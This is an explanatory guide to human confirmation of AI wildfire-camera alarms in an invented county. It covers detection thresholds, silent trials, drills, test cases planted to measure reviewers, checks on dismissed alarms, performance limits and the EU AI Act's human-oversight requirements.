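Suppose a county has ten fire stations and 40 cameras, each taking a picture every minute. In the dry season the detector raises 20 alarms a day, two of them for real fires. As in the earlier worked example, ignoring a real fire does 100 times as much harm as sending one engine for nothing, the harm from delay grows steadily until, after an hour, it equals the harm of ignoring the fire, and the reviewer approves 95% of true alarms and 10% of false ones.

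| Entry | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector finds smoke or flame in the same place in two pictures a minute apart | Many passing clouds and dust plumes will have moved on |
| Told at once | The reviewer, and the nearest station with the label "unreviewed" | The crew can get ready, which is easy to undo |
| Who confirms | A trained watch officer with no phones to answer, or a backup in a neighbouring county | Kerr County's dispatchers were too busy to send an approved alert |
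| Deadline | The backup gets the alarm after 45 seconds, and time runs out after 90 | With these figures, waiting stops being worthwhile just before two minutes |
| Timeout rule | One engine goes to look. If two are already out on unreviewed alarms, the fire duty officer decides | Sending an engine pays if more than about 1% of unanswered alarms are real, and the limit stops a faulty detector from emptying the stations |
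| Retraction | Whoever dismisses the alarm marks it "cancelled" and tells the crew, who must acknowledge | At Kenwood High School, the principal overlooked a cancellation |
| Record | The pictures, detector version, time of each step, reviewer's answer and what was really there | Without the last item, a wrongful dismissal looks like a correct one |

The reviewer decides only whether the picture shows smoke or flame that no permitted burn or known source explains. If the reviewer can't tell, the alarm goes to the backup, and if the backup can't tell either, an engine crew goes to look.

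Approval sends the usual crews but doesn't order an evacuation. In Falconer (2026), *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*, Jason Fallon, an intelligence chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, says people should make such decisions because a model's data might not show that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles. A watch officer looking at a screen may not know that either, so the fire officer in charge should decide whether to evacuate.

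### Setting the detection threshold

The county shouldn't accept whatever threshold the software comes with. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two publicly available detectors on 4,306 test images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images containing fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

Sandireddy's alternative starts from the miss rate the operator will accept. The operator collects *n* images of real fires, sorts them by the detector's score, and sets the threshold at the score in position *k*, counting from the lowest, where

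$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

and *α* is the acceptable miss rate. With 199 images and a 5% limit, *k* is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If a new fire resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions around the sorted scores, and in only ten of those would the detector miss it.

In Sandireddy's tests, a 5% limit led to false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images. A 1% limit raised that to between 6.7% and 21.9%, partly because the detectors found nothing in some images of real fires. Even the lower range would give this county far more false alarms than the 18 a day it has planned for. Its cameras take 57,600 pictures a day, so the detector would flag roughly 700 to 1,700 harmless ones. The number of false alarms would probably be lower, since many test images were chosen to look like fires, and one cloud may account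 for dozens of flagged pictures.

Requiring smoke to persist removes many false alarms. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), confirmation over time cut the share of harmless video clips that set off an alarm from 52% to 4%, and the system still caught 23 of 24 real fires. With only 24 fires, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%.

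An overall miss rate can also hide a higher miss rate for the fires that matter most. With the 5% limit, Sandireddy's detectors found only about 91% to 92% of images that showed smoke without flame, which is often how a wildfire first appears. The county should set its threshold using smoke-only images from its own cameras.

### Running the system silently

Before the rule takes effect, the detector should run for a whole dry season alongside the existing practice of waiting for emergency calls. Reviewers should respond to its alarms as they would in real use, but no fire engines should be sent because of them. The only exception is when an alarm reveals a real fire that nobody has reported, in which case a supervisor should log the time of the alarm and then call the fire in.

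The county then compares the log with every fire that anyone reported, including those the cameras never flagged. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023) reported that California's 2023 pilot correctly identified 77 fires in about two months, but a miss rate can't be calculated from that number alone. Some fires will be out of the cameras' sight. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimates that only 49.8% of 817 Californian fires in 2024 started within 10 kilometres of a camera in the state's main network, and 92.8% within 32 kilometres. These percentages are upper limits on the share of fires the cameras could detect at those distances, because the estimate assumes that they see everything within range.

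Tests should measure the delay from when smoke first becomes visible in a picture. *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness*, from the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes a 2021 trial of cameras made by the company Pano AI. The system detected 60% of deliberately lit test fires within four minutes of visible smoke, and 85% within ten. If the invented county's detector is that slow, improving it will save more time than hurrying a reviewer who already answers within 90 seconds.

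Silent running won't test the people who have to act, so the county also needs drills. They should take place at 3am and during shift changes, when the desk is most likely to be empty. In some drills, the first reviewer should not answer, so that the alarm goes to the backup and then to the timeout rule. Each drill should continue until the crew has acknowledged the retraction, unlike Hawaii's missile drills, which stopped once the alert was out. Hawaii's false alert also began with a drill at a shift change, so every message must be clearly marked as an exercise and supervisors on both shifts must know about the drill.

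A few drills will expose a wrong phone number but can't show that the procedure is reliable. Twelve successful drills in a row establish, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successful drills in a row.

### Planting known cases

The county can measure how well reviewers judge alarms by mixing test cases with known answers into their work. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell the test cases from real alarms. The software should keep test cases off the station's screens, ensure that approving one doesn't send an engine, and put live alarms ahead of them in the queue.

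Test cases with reliable answers take some care to find. In California, specialists watched recorded clips and told the software whether each showed a fire, according to Gulf News. Such clips are useful, but a specialist's judgment can be wrong. Sandireddy found that one "missed fire" in the test images was a white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which somebody had labelled as smoke. The most reliable examples are fires that crews reached and false alarms where a crew looked and found nothing burning. The test cases should include faint, distant smoke, because a perfect score on obvious fires shows little about how the system handles harder ones.

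In the worked example, confirming first can't pay unless the reviewer approves at least 92% of true alarms. Suppose a reviewer approves exactly 92%. The chance of approving 36 planted fires in a row is then

$$0.92^{36} \approx 0.0497$$

which is just under 5%, and a worse reviewer would have an even smaller chance. So 36 planted fires without a miss support the 92% requirement at 95% confidence. With 35 the chance would be 5.4%, which isn't quite enough.

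The test is very hard to pass, however. A reviewer who approves 95% of true alarms, and so meets the requirement, will usually miss at least one of the 36. A longer test can allow some misses at the same confidence:

| Planted fires | Misses allowed | Chance that a 95% reviewer passes | Chance that a 99% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 16% | 70% |
| 58 | 1 | 21% | 89% |
| 77 | 2 | 25% | 96% |

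A test would need more than 400 planted fires to give the 95% reviewer a four-in-five chance of passing. Failing a test of 36 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is poor. The county must also fix the number of planted fires in advance, because if managers add cases whenever somebody fails, a poor reviewer may eventually pass by luck. Anyone who wants to decide as the results come in should use a sequential test like Wald's, which allows for repeated checking.

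The test must also include planted false alarms, because a reviewer who approves everything would get all 36 fires right. Including them also keeps fires as rare as they are in normal work, and people miss more fires when fires are rare. If one live alarm in ten is true, 36 planted fires require 324 planted false alarms. At four planted cases a day, the test takes 90 days for the whole team, or about a year and a half to test six reviewers separately. A pooled test is more practical but can hide one weak reviewer, because each reviewer sees only about six fires, and someone who misses a third of fires still has about a 9% chance of catching all six.

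### Following up dismissed alarms

Crews check only the alarms that reviewers approve, so a reviewer who dismisses a real fire gets no sign of the mistake. In EPRI's trial, analysts screened the alarms, and more than 90% of the roughly 50 alerts they sent to electricity companies were accurate. That figure doesn't show how many real fires the analysts dismissed, if any.

Checking a random sample of dismissed alarms won't find many mistakes. Over 90 days, the invented county's reviewers would dismiss about 1,470 alarms, nine of them for real fires. A random sample of 100 would have a better than even chance of including none of the nine.

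The county should instead compare every dismissed alarm with fires that anyone reports nearby over the next day, using emergency calls, crews' logs and satellite data. Software can do most of this. For each reported fire within the cameras' view, the county can also see whether the detector missed it or a reviewer dismissed the alarm, and so which step to fix.

Some small fires burn out before anyone reports them, so matching won't find them. The camera should therefore keep watching a dismissed spot for half an hour and raise a new alarm if the smoke grows. A crew could also visit a few dismissed locations each month, chosen at random.

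### What to measure in use

| Measure | What reopens the rule | What to consider first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms (10% expected) | Above 15% or below 5% over 90 days | If high, sending an engine before confirmation. If low, the detection threshold |
| Confirmation time (half within 30 seconds, 95% within 60) | The slowest 5% take more than 75 seconds, even if the typical time hasn't changed | Staffing on the slow shifts |
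| Requests nobody answers (1% expected) | Above 2%, or several on the same shift | The backup and the phone links |
| Wrongful dismissals (5% of real fires expected) | 15 or more in 90 days | The reviewers' workload, the pictures they see, and whether to wait for them at all |
| Time from dismissal to the crew's acknowledgement (one minute expected) | More than two minutes, or any crew that arrives without knowing | The channel, and who may retract |

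If more than 15% of alarms are true, the rule is reconsidered, because in the worked example waiting for a reviewer who is right 95% of the time is no longer worthwhile above that share.

These limits can also raise false alarms. With 180 real fires in 90 days, reviewers who still approve 95% of them would reach 15 wrongful dismissals in only about 4% of such periods. A limit of five a month is the same rate, but it would be reached in about 18% of months even if approval stayed at 95%, and it would be slightly less likely to detect a real fall to 90%. After a single wrongful dismissal, it is still worth checking what the reviewer saw, but one case is a weak reason to change the rule.

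Sandireddy warns that a threshold may stop working when cameras, scenes or weather change, so the county should recheck the rule after a software update, a camera move or the first weeks of autumn fog, even if the performance figures haven't changed. The county can run a revised rule silently alongside the old one and test both on the same planted cases, using reviewers who haven't seen those cases.

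### When the law fixes the order

An operator can't always choose the order by comparing consequences. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires *confirm first* with two reviewers for remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in a crowd. *Recital 17* defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The definition excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks.

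Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both need the competence, training and authority to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Silence can't count as approval, so if either person doesn't respond before the timeout, the organisation must not act. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the two people may come from different organisations and may include the system's operator. The requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary delay, and it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically.

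Requiring approval from two reviewers suits cases where a false match could get an innocent person arrested, as long as the second reviewer decides before seeing the first one's answer.

The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because some of the most harmful mistakes happen in those fields. A police force might be exempt, while a broadcaster searching its archive for a politician's face, which the European Commission lists as a covered use, would need two people to check each match.

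The requirement isn't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it to this group of systems from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A wildfire camera doesn't identify people, so Article 14(5) wouldn't apply to it. But the Act's list of high-risk systems, as copied by SpringLex, also includes AI used to dispatch firefighters. In Europe, a camera whose timeout rule sends a fire engine might fall under the rest of Article 14, which requires that people can override the system's output and stop it safely. The invented rule would then need a stop button for the automatic dispatch and a drill in which someone uses it.
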